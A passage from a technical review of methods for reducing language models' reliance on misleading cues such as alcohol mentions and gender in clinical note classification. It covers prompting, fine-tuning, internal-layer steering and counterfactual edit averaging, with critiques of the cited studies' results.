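where p₁ is the false-positive rate among drinkers and p₀ is the rate among other patients. For Llama-70B it comes to 4.8 with no examples, 7.0 with three examples and 7.0 again with chain-of-thought. So the extra improvement from step-by-step reasoning is about what general caution would produce. The ratio with the warning is 12.0, though that figure is imprecise because it depends on only 12 false positives among the non-drinkers. By this measure, none of the prompts weakened Llama-70B's association between alcohol and drugs.

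Fine-tuning did better on alcohol, cutting the 8B model's gap from 35.7 to 20.3 points and its odds ratio from 4.6 to 3.5. The training notes had no counterfactual edits. They presumably helped because they include drinkers labelled as not using drugs, so training penalized the model each time it inferred drug use from drinking. The results for smoking are less clear, since the gap fell from 40.4 to 29.1 points but the odds ratio rose from 5.6 to 7.3. The training and test notes also came from the same hospital, so it is unclear how the model would do elsewhere.

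The same prompts had different effects on two other large models. Qwen-72B with three examples had a false-positive rate of 62.8% among drinkers, which fell to 34.4% with the warning and 29.0% with chain-of-thought. But its rate among non-drinkers also started very high, at 46.9%, so most of its errors had little to do with alcohol. For Med42, a version of Llama-70B adapted to medicine, the warning barely lowered the rate among drinkers (66.9% to 62.8%). Chain-of-thought lowered it to 48.3%, which still left a gap of 41.5 points between drinkers and non-drinkers.

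### Deleting the alcohol, and comparing men with women

Sakib and colleagues removed the mentions of alcohol and ran the models again to see how much those mentions mattered. With no examples in the prompt, Llama-70B's false-positive rate fell from 66.2% to 55.2% among drinkers and from 28.8% to 25.2% among other patients. The fine-tuned model's rate fell from 32.4% to 26.9% among drinkers, while its rate among other patients stayed the same.

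The mention of alcohol therefore caused some of the false positives. But after the deletion, Llama-70B still had a gap of 29.9 points, about four-fifths of the original. Part of it may come from other differences between the notes, such as more smoking or more vague phrases about past problems.

Alternatively, the deletion may have been incomplete. SHAC's annotators marked a "trigger" for each substance, usually a single word. In the paper's example, "Patient occasionally uses alcohol," removing only the marked word would leave "Patient occasionally uses", which sounds more like drug use than the original.

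The study also found more false positives for men than for women in some models. Among drinkers, Llama-70B without examples had false positive rates of 71.2% for men and 53.7% for women, and the fine-tuned model had rates of 36.5% and 22.0%. Sakib and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use gender as a cue, but the evidence is weak. They compared different patients instead of swapping the gender in the same notes, and men's notes may describe heavier drinking. The percentages also imply that only 41 of the drinkers were women. Qwen-72B showed the reverse pattern, with rates of 60.6% for men and 68.3% for women.

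One row of the gender results must contain a mistake. For patients who both smoke and drink, Llama-70B's overall rate is 73.3%, but the separate rates are 81.8% for women and 84.6% for men, and an overall rate can't be lower than both of the rates it combines.

### What happens to missed cases

Sakib and colleagues report only false positives, on the grounds that wrongly labelling a patient as a drug user can stigmatise them. That is a good reason to care about false positives, but a model can also lower them by answering "none" more often and missing more drug users. Both prompts might have had this effect to some degree, but readers cannot tell without the share of real drug users that each prompt found.

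Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Case Prompting to Mitigate Large Language Model Bias for ICU Mortality Prediction*, measured both kinds of error. They asked Qwen3-32B to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using structured data such as lab results instead of clinical notes. One prompt warned the model not to base predictions on age, sex or ethnicity. Another combined this warning with step-by-step reasoning about the patient's physiology. The AUROC in the table is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.

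| Prompt | Deaths found | False positives, men | False positives, women | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.5% | 30.6% | 22.3% | 0.806 |
| Warning | 70.5% | 33.6% | 26.7% | 0.791 |
| Warning and reasoning | 63.2% | 24.2% | 20.7% | 0.785 |
| Similar past case | 85.0% | 25.9% | 25.6% | 0.873 |

Combining the warning with step-by-step reasoning lowered false positives for both sexes and cut the difference between men and women from 8.3 to 3.5 points, but the model also found fewer of the deaths and its AUROC fell. It predicted death less often without getting any better at distinguishing patients who would die from those who wouldn't. The same thing could easily have happened with drug use. The warning on its own made every figure worse except the difference between the sexes.

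The best prompt showed the model a similar earlier patient whom it had misjudged, and that patient's actual outcome. With this prompt, the model identified more deaths, and the difference between men and women almost disappeared. However, the researchers drew these cases from a training set of more than 31,000 patients with known outcomes, so this method needs labelled data, as fine-tuning does.

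### A much worse result on sixteen diseases

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib et al., 2026) reports a very different result for chain-of-thought. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B judge from discharge summaries in the i2b2 obesity set whether patients had each of 16 diseases. They tried chain-of-thought prompting, telling the model to rely strictly on documented clinical findings, and telling it to be objective. For each prompt change, they measured the share of wrong answers it corrected (the fix rate) and the share of right answers it made wrong (the break rate).

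| Change to the prompt | Fix rate | Break rate | Fixes minus breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| Rely on clinical findings | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Be objective | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |

Judging by these figures, the original model was right about 87% of the time. Right answers therefore outnumbered wrong ones by more than six to one, so a prompt that makes 1% of the right answers wrong has to fix between 6% and 7% of the errors to keep accuracy the same. The two milder instructions fixed slightly too few errors to do this and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Chain-of-thought lowered it to about 50%.

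Bad medical reasoning alone is unlikely to explain a fall of that size, and the scoring may account for much of it. The plain prompt asked for only one word: "Yes", "No" or "Questionable". The chain-of-thought prompt asked for reasoning followed by a final line in a set format. The researchers counted a new output with no readable answer as wrong, but left out cases where the original output was unreadable. If a model first answered correctly, then reasoned correctly but didn't follow the format or ran out of space, it would have been scored as changing a right answer to a wrong one. The paper doesn't give the share of unreadable answers.

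The answer "Questionable" could have done similar damage. The researchers excluded patients whose correct label was "Questionable", so that answer was presumably always wrong for the patients who remained. But the prompt called for reasoning about the evidence "for and against" each diagnosis, and a model that has just listed arguments on both sides may well choose "Questionable".

The same model, Llama-3.1-8B, did much better in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning for 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages. Its average score rose by 0.4 points with reasoning. That average could include a large drop on one task, but it suggests that the model can usually reason and still return a usable answer. The 47.5% break rate is therefore probably not a good estimate of the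 harm that reasoning itself does.

### Why the two studies disagree

The 2025 and 2026 studies never ran the same model and prompt on the same notes. They differ in at least four ways that could matter: model size, text length, task and measure.

Model size alone can't explain why reasoning helped the 70B model in one study and hurt the 8B model in the other. Wu and colleagues found some support for size as a factor. Reasoning lowered the scores of 82 of the 95 models, and the relative loss averaged about 6% in the strongest fifth and 10% in the weakest. But Llama-3.1-70B lost 4.0 points, while the 8B version gained 0.4.

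The length of the notes is a more plausible explanation. A social history section in SHAC is often a few lines long, whereas a discharge summary can run to several pages. A model that writes out the relevant facts from a long text has more chances to omit one or get one wrong. Wu and colleagues found that the loss from reasoning grew with the length of the reasoning, from about 5% to about 15% in GPT-4o. Longer reasoning tends to go with harder cases, but direct answers on the same cases deteriorated much less. Wu and colleagues measured the length of the reasoning, not of the note, so this is only indirect evidence about discharge summaries.

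The tasks also differ in how much inference they require. To classify drug status in SHAC, a model mostly has to find the relevant line in the note. The i2b2 prompt told the model to consider implicit clinical indicators as well as explicit mentions, and reasoning step by step about those indicators could lead it to infer a disease from a medication or a lab value. The fix and break rates can't show whether this happened, because they don't separate false positives from missed cases.

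The most important difference between the two studies may be how they measured errors. The 2025 study counted only false positives, so any prompt that made the model more cautious would have scored better. The 2026 study counted every kind of error and penalised unreadable answers. Both results could accurately describe the same effect, in which the model answers "yes" less often and sometimes fails to answer. Checking this would require the missed cases from the 2025 study and the unreadable answers from the 2026 study.

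Wu and colleagues' results make it unlikely that step-by-step reasoning improves clinical classification in general. Only 13 models had no measurable loss, and the largest gain was 2.2 points. Rewording the prompts didn't reverse the loss in any of the four models they retested. Unreadable answers may contribute to the loss, since for one analysis they had to leave out models that gave valid answers less than 90% of the time. Their study doesn't measure how much models rely on cues such as alcohol or gender, and a prompt could in principle reduce that reliance while lowering accuracy.

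### Gender in the prompt

The 2026 study by Sakib and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B's reliance on gender with the plain prompt. Changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 25.1% of cases on average, ranging from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension. The rate for diabetes was 35.1%.

To get these figures, the researchers left the notes unedited, added the sentence "The patient is a [gender]" to the prompt, and ran each note once with each gender. If a note contained "he" or "she", one of the two prompts contradicted it, and the contradiction may have caused some of the flips. The study also lacks the paraphrase baseline that Yang and colleagues recommend, so it is unclear how often an irrelevant change of wording would have caused flips.

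Gout and gallstones had the two lowest flip rates, which is also odd if the model was using gender as evidence, because both diseases differ in frequency between men and women. The flips seem at least as likely to come from general instability on uncertain cases as from a learned association between men and hypertension. They are errors either way, because a sentence in the prompt does not change a patient's blood pressure.

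The paper reports how flip rates changed after its own correction method, described below, but not after chain-of-thought or the other prompts. The best evidence on how those prompts affect flip rates comes from emergency medicine. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs of short cases from the records of a Boston emergency department. The two cases in a pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five models rated each case's urgency on the five-level scale that American triage nurses use.

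The researchers tried a plain prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt that went through the complaint, the vital signs and the resources needed, and a warning not to let demographics influence the decision. They also tried removing the patient's name, age and gender. The table gives the share of pairs in which the two patients got different ratings.

| Model | Plain | Chain-of-thought | Warning | Details removed |
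|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.6% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 46.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 57.5% | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 46.9% | 34.3% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.9% | 48.9% | 63.5% |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the flip rate in four of the five models, and the warning raised it in three. Gemini's rate held steady under chain-of-thought, but this doesn't show that the prompt worked, because the model put 93% of all patients in the most urgent category. Agreement with the nurses' ratings fell in all five models. Young and Matthews suggest that a model asked to list risk factors treats each one as a reason to rate the patient as more urgent.

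Young and Matthews also conclude that reasoning makes models more sensitive to gender, but their last column gives reason to doubt this. With the name, age and gender removed, the two cases in a pair should be identical, so any remaining flips must come almost entirely from random variation between runs. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, this variation is at least as large as the flip rate with the plain prompt. Young and Matthews reran identical cases only with Gemini, where 0.4% of the ratings changed. Small random differences have more room to grow in a long chain of reasoning, so much of the increase under chain-of-thought may also be noise.

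The direction of the flips is more informative, because noise should favour neither sex. With the plain prompt, DeepSeek's flips gave the woman the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man. With the identifying details removed, the ratio was exactly 1, so this model did treat women as less urgent. Under chain-of-thought the ratio fell to 1.35, but there were so many more flips that the excess against women rose from about 4 to about 9 per 100 pairs. With the warning, the excess stayed at about 4.

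The warning did help Gemini, whose ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10 with no loss of accuracy. In GPT-4.1-Nano, it lowered the ratio from close to 1 to 0.80, so men now tended to get the less urgent rating. Because the effect differed between models and these cases were short structured summaries, a hospital would have to test a warning on its own model and on real notes before relying on it.

### Instructions that put demographics into the answer

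Young and Matthews suspect that a fairness warning can backfire by drawing attention to the details it tells the model to ignore. Mardian and Liu (2026) studied a related effect in 47 models in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*. They took medical multiple-choice questions and added one sentence asking the model to pay attention to equity, for example to account for disparities affecting racial and ethnic minorities. They counted how often the answer mentioned a demographic detail, such as race or income, that was not in the question.

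The share rose from 0.7% to 33.1%, with an increase in every model. Adding an irrelevant sentence left it at 0.7%, and a sentence of similar length about evidence-based reasoning had far less effect than the equity sentence, so the content of the instruction caused the change, not the extra text. The wording also mattered a great deal, with rates ranging from 14% to 56% across versions.

Most of these additions were harmless. Of the additions, 91% were general statements about a population, which is more or less what an instruction to consider disparities calls for. In 0.71% of all answers with the equity sentence, the model invented a detail about the particular patient. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had correctly diagnosed a woman with silent thyroiditis, a painless inflammation of the thyroid. With the equity sentence added, it discussed rates among Black and Hispanic women and switched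 to an incorrect diagnosis of Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

Mardian and Liu report that the added demographic details changed the chosen answer in 2.4% of responses, nearly always to a wrong one, but overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 72.8% to 72.0%. If the 2.4% had all been right before, other answers must have improved by about 1.6 points. A language model judged whether the demographic detail had influenced the answer, and it may have been more likely to attribute the answer to that detail when the answer was wrong. The fall in accuracy is therefore the safer estimate of the harm.

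Telling a model to think about demographics is close to the opposite of telling it to ignore them, so this study doesn't show that warnings against a cue have the same effect. But it shows that one sentence can introduce a cue into the model's reasoning when the patient's record doesn't contain it. A warning that names alcohol or gender carries some of that risk. The 2025 warning to treat each behaviour separately names no substance, which may be an advantage.

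### Correcting the answer inside the model

Sakib and colleagues' own proposal in 2026 was to leave the prompt alone and adjust the model's answer as it forms. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the state of any layer into scores for possible next words. This makes it possible to see which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. For layer ℓ, the margin is

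m(ℓ) = score of "Yes" − score of "No".

Trajectory-guided steering compares the margin at an early layer, mₑ, with the margin at the last layer, mₗ. The software picks the early layer separately for each note, just before the model first commits to an answer. It then computes a correction e:

- If the two margins have opposite signs, e = 0.
- If they have the same sign and |mₗ| − |mₑ| is above a threshold τ, e = mₑ.
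- If they have the same sign, the growth is τ or less and mₑ is positive, e = −mₑ.
- Otherwise, e = 0.

The margin that decides the answer becomes m + 2αe, where α sets the strength of the correction. In the main experiment, both α and τ were 0.5.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early margin is 1.2 in favour of "Yes" and the last margin is 1.0. The later layers added no support for "Yes", so the method subtracts 1.2, which lowers the margin to −0.2 and changes the answer to "No". If the last margin were 3.0, the method would treat the growth as support for "Yes" and add 1.2, raising the margin to 4.2.

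It is less obvious how pushing a "Yes" further towards "Yes" can fix an error. Sakib and colleagues say that in most errors of this kind the layers favour the right answer but the model generates a different one. They don't explain why. The model may have answered "Questionable", which the margin between "Yes" and "No" doesn't include. In that case, some of the benefit would come from getting the model to give a definite answer, not from removing a bias.

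The method corrected 17.7% of the errors on the 16 diseases and made 1.3% of the right answers wrong, for a net gain of 201 correct answers. Accuracy rose by only about one point, but all three prompts had lowered it. The gain depended on choosing which notes to correct. When the researchers applied the correction to every note, the share of correct "Yes" answers that became wrong rose from 0.1% to 6.4%. Adding a constant push to every note did more harm than good at every strength they tried.

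The average flip rate for gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5%, with the largest drops for hypertension (53.5% to 38.0%) and diabetes (35.1% to 21.5%). The flip rate rose slightly for two diseases, and accuracy fell for five. Because the method has no information about which cue is misleading the model, Sakib and colleagues checked whether it had reduced flips simply by fixing easy errors. Steering fixed 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the stated gender changed, and 4.9% of the errors that occurred with both genders. A uniform push towards the correct answer fixed the two kinds about equally often (13.7% and 14.8%), so the gender-dependent errors weren't easier to fix in general.

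Steering also worked on drug status in SHAC, where it corrected 78.9% of the 8B model's errors and turned 2.7% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Removing mentions of alcohol and smoking changed 31.7% of the model's predictions before steering and 16.8% after. This is more direct evidence of reduced reliance on the cue than the 2025 study provides for any prompt. But the researchers didn't run chain-of-thought or the warning on SHAC this time, so the methods still haven't been compared directly on the same notes.

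The method needs no edited notes, but it needs some labelled ones to set its strength, α. On SHAC, the α that worked best for the 16 diseases produced a small net loss, and the researchers had to double α. The method also requires access to the model's internal layers, which rules out most commercial models, and the researchers tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

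## Counterfactual questions and edits at prediction time

Another way to probe a prediction is to test how it would change if one detail of the case were different. Researchers use "counterfactual" for two procedures that do this. In one, the model answers a hypothetical question, such as whether a person would still be at risk if they ate normally. In the other, an editor changes the text and the model runs again on the new version.

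### What-if questions about mental health

Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *ProMind-LLM*, built a system that judges whether a person needs professional mental health support. For each week, a language model reads the person's own reports of mood, stress and fatigue, along with fitness-tracker data such as sleep, heart rate and exercise. The prompt tells the model to look for causal links between the reports and the tracker data, question those links with what-if scenarios and then answer yes or no. One suggested question is whether stress would fall if the person slept normally. The model should give the link more or less importance depending on its answer to that question.

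The researchers used two public datasets: PMData, which covers 16 people over five months, and Globem, which covers 497 people over four years. They tested on a random quarter of the people in Globem. Neither dataset came with risk labels, so the researchers assigned them and psychologists reviewed them. About 10% of the cases in PMData and 23% in Globem were positive.

ProMind-LLM has 7 billion parameters and extra training on mental health texts. Its F1 was 0.712 on PMData and 0.765 on Globem, behind GPT-4o (0.800 and 0.783) but ahead of the much larger Qwen2-72B (0.604 and 0.684). All of these models used the what-if prompt, so the comparison doesn't show whether the questions helped. The ablation tests this by replacing the what-if prompt with ordinary chain-of-thought. It also tests a separate step in which the model first rewrites the long lists of sensor readings in a shorter format.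 The table gives F1 scores.

| Model and dataset | Raw readings, ordinary reasoning | Raw readings, what-if prompt | Shortened readings, ordinary reasoning | Shortened readings, what-if prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, PMData | 0.729 | 0.726 | 0.767 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4o, Globem | 0.675 | 0.713 | 0.725 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2-72B, PMData | 0.495 | 0.507 | 0.514 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2-72B, Globem | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.655 | 0.684 |
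| ProMind-LLM, PMData | 0.426 | 0.422 | 0.644 | 0.712 |
| ProMind-LLM, Globem | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.748 | 0.765 |

The what-if prompt raised F1 by an average of 0.02 with the raw readings and 0.05 with the shortened ones. For ProMind-LLM, shortening the readings had a much larger effect. The small gain from the prompt may not come from the what-if questions, because the same prompt also adds a search for links between reports and behaviour.

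The PMData results also depend on very few positive cases. Sixteen people over five months give roughly 350 weeks of data, about 35 of them positive. With shortened readings, the what-if prompt raised ProMind-LLM's recall from 54.3% to 66.7%, which means it correctly identified about four more positive weeks, while its accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.8%.

Zheng and colleagues measured only how well the system predicts, not whether it relies on a cue. In one test they removed all the behaviour data, which made predictions worse, but they didn't change any individual suspected cue and run the model again.

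Another problem is that the questions are about what would happen to the person, whereas a model's reliance on a cue depends on what happens to its prediction when the text changes. In the graph from the first section, the evidence is an effect of the condition. For example, depression often disturbs sleep, so poor sleep can be a sign of depression even if a sleeping pill wouldn't improve the depression. A model that discounted every sign whose removal wouldn't help the patient would lose good evidence.

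The procedure doesn't check the model's answers. According to the model's answer in the published sample, keeping vigorous activity at the level of previous weeks could improve the person's mood through "higher endorphin release". But the tracker had recorded more vigorous activity that week than in previous weeks, so keeping to the earlier level would have meant less activity.

### Front-door adjustment in online conversations

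Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Causal Reasoning for Suicide Ideation Detection Through Online Conversations*, sort posts and their replies into four levels of suicide risk. They try to account for hidden factors, such as a tendency to copy others, that affect both what people write and how much danger they are in. Their method draws on front-door adjustment, which estimates the effect of X on Y when a hidden cause influences both.

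The method needs a measurable middle step M that carries all of X's effect on Y. The hidden cause may affect M only through X. In an invented example, half of all posts attract hostile replies. Despair follows in 60% of those cases and in 20% of the others. The table gives the share of people at high risk.

| | Hostile replies | No hostile replies |
|---|---|---|
| Despair | 50% | 30% |
| No despair | 30% | 10% |

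Overall, 42% of people with hostile replies are at high risk (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30%), compared with 14% of the others. Some of that gap comes from hidden differences between the two groups. Front-door adjustment removes them by first averaging each row over both groups, which gives 40% with despair and 20% without. Hostile replies would then put 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% = 32% of people at high risk, and their absence 24%. The replies themselves account for 8 of the 28 points. In symbols,

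P(Y | do(X)) = Σₘ P(m | X) Σₓ′ P(x′) P(Y | m, x′),

where do(X) means that somebody sets X instead of merely observing it.

In the suicide-risk system, M is a guess about how the poster would react to the replies. One language-model agent proposes a reaction, two more criticise it and a fourth writes the final version. They do this ten times, and software sorts the results into three clusters. If five of the ten fall into one cluster, P(m | X) for that cluster is 0.5. Another agent reads the conversation, a typical reaction from one cluster and four labelled examples, one for each risk level. It predicts the risk three times per cluster, and the system combines the predictions, weighting them by each cluster's P(m | X).

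This loosely imitates front-door adjustment. The author never had the reaction that the language model made up, so it can't be the step through which the replies affected them. The front-door formula also averages over other conversations, whereas the agent still sees the original one, with four examples in place of the rest.

Even an exact calculation might give a screening service the wrong number. Li and colleagues list underlying mental health conditions among the hidden factors, and these are real reasons for concern. In the invented example, 42% of the people with hostile replies are at high risk, and a service deciding whom to contact needs that figure, at least while the hidden factors stay the same.

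The full system had the best weighted F1 (an average over the four levels, weighted by their size) on both datasets. On the Suicidal Comment Tree dataset, it scored 0.511. The best of 13 baselines, a small Qwen model that adjusts for the emotions in a text, scored 0.448, and GPT-5 scored 0.332. On the second dataset, the system scored 0.377 and the best baseline scored 0.343. But the system classified only 37.7% of the conversations in that dataset correctly, while two baselines reached 38.5% and 40.0%.

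The ablation on the first dataset removed one part at a time.

| Version | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.511 |
| One agent imagining reactions instead of four | 0.494 |
| Small model predicting risk from the reactions alone | 0.471 |
| No imagined reactions | 0.344 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the imagined reactions are crucial, but every figure they report for the last version is identical to the result for DeepSeek-Chat with a plain prompt. That version therefore seems to have also lost the labelled examples and the voting, and either loss could explain part of the drop. On the second dataset, a prompt with examples scored 0.325 and chain-of-thought 0.320, both below the plain prompt's 0.343, so the examples alone don't explain the gain there. Repeated voting still might explain it, since the full system makes about 49 model calls per conversation.

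The third row is the most informative about front-door adjustment. Without the step meant to remove hidden bias, the system kept about three-quarters of its gain over the plain prompt, even though a smaller model was making the predictions. The study reports only precision, recall and F1. Like the ProMind-LLM study, it doesn't test whether changing a suspected cue changes the prediction.

### Running the edit instead of imagining it

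A what-if question can also be about how an edit to the prompt would change the model's own answer, and anyone can check the reply by making the edit. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this for thousands of general prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters.

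They also trained models to predict whether such edits would change their answers. The predictions improved, but a different model trained on the same results did equally well, so there was no sign that the models had an advantage in predicting their own behavior. Karvonen and colleagues point out that someone with access to the model could simply run it on the edited input.

Models are also unreliable when they choose the edit themselves. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) reports that when a model edits a text to produce a target answer, it often gives a different answer to the edited text. In the medical test by Purkayastha and colleagues, only a quarter of such edits were valid. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) says the model has to judge the edited text in a fresh conversation, because seeing its first answer could bias the second.

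### Averaging over edited versions

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use real edits to correct predictions as well as to test them. For each new text, an editor writes one version for every value of the cue. The model classifies all the versions, and the final probability is a weighted average,

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) · p(xₛ).

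Here xₛ is the text with the cue set to s, p is the model's probability for the label, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. Feder and colleagues train on similar edits, but this method doesn't change the model's parameters.

The invented hospital from the first section shows how this works. Take a note that contains no other evidence about drug use. The model gives 40% if the note mentions alcohol and 6.7% if it doesn't. The correct answer for a clinic where the mention means nothing is the base rate, 20%. Equal weights give

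0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 6.7% = 23.3%,

which is close but slightly too high. Alcohol comes up in 400 of the hospital's 1,000 notes, and weights of 0.4 and 0.6 recover the right figure:

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 6.7% = 20%.

The result is the same whether or not the original note mentioned alcohol, because the model sees both versions either way.

When a note contains other evidence, the right weight on the alcohol version is the share, among training notes with the same evidence, that mention alcohol. This share is higher when the evidence of drug use is stronger, because drug users' notes mention alcohol more often. As before, the table is based on the assumption that the mention is independent of the other evidence within each group.

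| Chance of drug use from the other evidence | With alcohol | Without alcohol | Equal weights | Right weight on the alcohol version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 6.7% | 23.3% | 0.40 |
| 30% | 53.3% | 10.9% | 32.1% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 96% | 72% | 84% | 0.75 |

In each row, the right weight brings the average back to the figure in the first column. Equal weights don't, but they keep the patients in the same order. Matton and colleagues prove that this holds for any fixed weights, because changing the cue shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every note:

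log-odds of p(xₛ) = log-odds from the evidence + log [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)].

The last term is about +0.98 for a mention of alcohol and −1.25 for its absence. A hospital can therefore use equal weights if it only wants to review the highest-risk patients first, but it needs better weights if it wants accurate probabilities.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The new hospital can differ from the old one only in how the cue relates to the label. The model's probabilities must match the true rates in its training data, and the editor must change only the cue.

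### Choosing the weights without training data

A user of a finished model usually can't count how often its training notes mention alcohol. Matton and colleagues estimate the weights from the model instead, using the probability L that it assigns to the whole text of each version:

wₛ(x) = L(xₛ) / Σₛ′ L(xₛ′).

This works if L matches the training data and the versions differ in probability only because of the cue. The second condition could easily fail for alcohol. L is the product of all the token probabilities, so adding "Drinks two beers a night" to a note lowers it sharply, however common drinkers are. The version without the line would get nearly all the weight. Replacing the line with one of similar length, such as "Does not drink any beer", would reduce the problem.

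An automatic check on unlabelled texts decides whether to trust these weights. It falls back on equal weights in any of three situations:

- Changing the cue shifts the log-odds by less than 0.5 on average, so there is little to correct.
- One version typically gets more than 80% of the weight.
- The weight on the cue value that favours the label doesn't clearly rise with the other evidence for that label.

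In the invented hospital, the shift is about 2.2, and the correct weight on the alcohol version rises from 0.40 to 0.75.

### Results outside medicine

These experiments used no clinical data. In one task, six open-weight models judged whether solutions to maths problems were correct, and the cue was an added opinion such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In the other, they decided whether a short biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was gender. The researchers fine-tuned the models on data in which 95% of attorneys were men and 95% of paralegals were women, then reversed the correlation in the test data. The table gives AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

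| Fine-tuning and task | No edits | Equal weights | Model-based weights | Automatic choice | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the whole text, maths | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| On the whole text, occupation | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| On the answer only, maths | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.676 | 0.791 |
| On the answer only, occupation | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
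| None, maths | 0.113 | 0.609 | 0.621 | 0.609 | – |
| None, occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | 0.793 | 0.792 | – |

Averaging removed most of the damage, and in three of the four fine-tuned settings the automatic choice did about as well as retraining on balanced data, or better. Model-based weights worked best in models that had learned to predict the whole text. This is consistent with the theory, since only those models had been fitted to the probabilities the weights use. A good ranking didn't always lead to good decisions. With equal weights, the fine-tuned models classified only about 52% of the maths solutions correctly at the usual 50% threshold.

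Averaging also lowers scores when the correlation still holds. On test data that matched the training data, models fine-tuned on the whole text scored 0.961 in maths without edits and 0.725 with the automatic choice. For occupation, they scored 0.988 and 0.921.

The occupation task was also made easier for the editor. Claude Opus rewrote the biographies, Claude Sonnet checked them, and the researchers kept only paralegal biographies that Opus could rewrite successfully, whereas a hospital can't leave out notes that are hard to edit. To reverse the correlation, the researchers also had to change the gender in at least 456 of the 582 test biographies beforehand.

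### An earlier test on hospital notes

Cotta and Maddison (2024) tested a related method on clinical text in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*. The model rewrites a text to hide the cue, rewrites it again with a randomly chosen cue value, and classifies the result. Their clinical task was to find a history of alcohol abuse in MIMIC-III notes, with the patient's employment as the cue. The table gives the bias in percentage points, measured as the largest gap in the rate of positive answers between patients who differed in employment but had the same correct label.

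| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-turbo | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Chain-of-thought | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Request for an unbiased answer | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Request to think about how to avoid bias | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Rewriting and rerunning | 4 | 4 | 20 |

Rewriting helped two of the three models. The test used 200 notes, about 50 in each group, so one changed answer moves a group's rate by about 2 points. The improvement for GPT-3.5 comes to about three notes. Across all nine of the study's combinations of task and cue, rewriting lowered bias in 23 of 27 cases, compared with 14 for the best alternative.

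The clinical test used one rewrite per note instead of three because the notes were long. The rewriting prompt also included the model's first guess at the label and required the new text to fit that guess. If the model had guessed "alcohol abuse" because the patient was unemployed, the rewrite could carry that mistake into the final prediction.

### What each procedure needs

| Procedure | Known cue | Reliable editor | Token probabilities | Extra model runs |
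|---|---|---|---|---|
| What-if questions in the prompt | No | No | No | None, but a longer answer |
| Imagined reactions from several agents | No | No | No | About 48 per conversation |
| Edits with equal weights | Yes | Yes | For the answer | One edit and one prediction per cue value |
| Edits with model-based weights | Yes | Yes | For the answer and the whole text | The same, plus scoring each version |

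Imagined edits take less work than real ones because the user doesn't have to change the text, but they don't measure how much the model relies on a cue. Real edits measure this by comparing predictions across versions of the text, though a paraphrase baseline is still needed to separate the cue's effect from general sensitivity to wording. Trajectory-guided steering, the correction proposed by Sakib and colleagues, doesn't require a known cue or an editor, but it does require access to the model's internal layers.

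Many commercial services don't provide the probability of an input text, so their users have to use equal weights. The editor is probably the harder requirement to meet in a hospital. When Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues checked their edited intensive-care notes, they found no errors in the demographic details, which came from structured records, but about 5% of the vital signs that a language model had extracted from the text were wrong. Mentions of alcohol could be even harder to edit, because a long note may contain several and the editor has to find them all.

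## Wrong causes and other errors that remain

A model that no longer infers drug use from alcohol can still misread what a text says about causes. The risk is greatest when the label is a cause, for example when a researcher wants to know why people on a support forum are depressed. A post that mentions a lost job should be labeled "job loss" only if the writer is the person who lost it and the post presents the loss as the reason for the depression. If a model names something in the text as the cause without that support, the error is a misattributed cause.

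The table gives an invented post for each of the main errors.

| Error | Invented post | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| An accompanying fact taken as the cause | "Cried through my whole shift at the bakery. Nothing has been right since Mum died." | Work is the cause |
| The wrong cause chosen among several | "She left in March. That's when I started drinking, and now my boss has noticed." | Drinking is the root cause |
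| Another person's experience, or a past state, ascribed to the writer now | "My brother got depressed when he lost his job. I had a bad year once too, but I'm fine." | The writer is depressed about a lost job |
| The right evidence, but the wrong conclusion | "Whenever I stop taking my pills I can't get out of bed." | The pills cause the low mood |

### Sorting causes in the CAMS dataset

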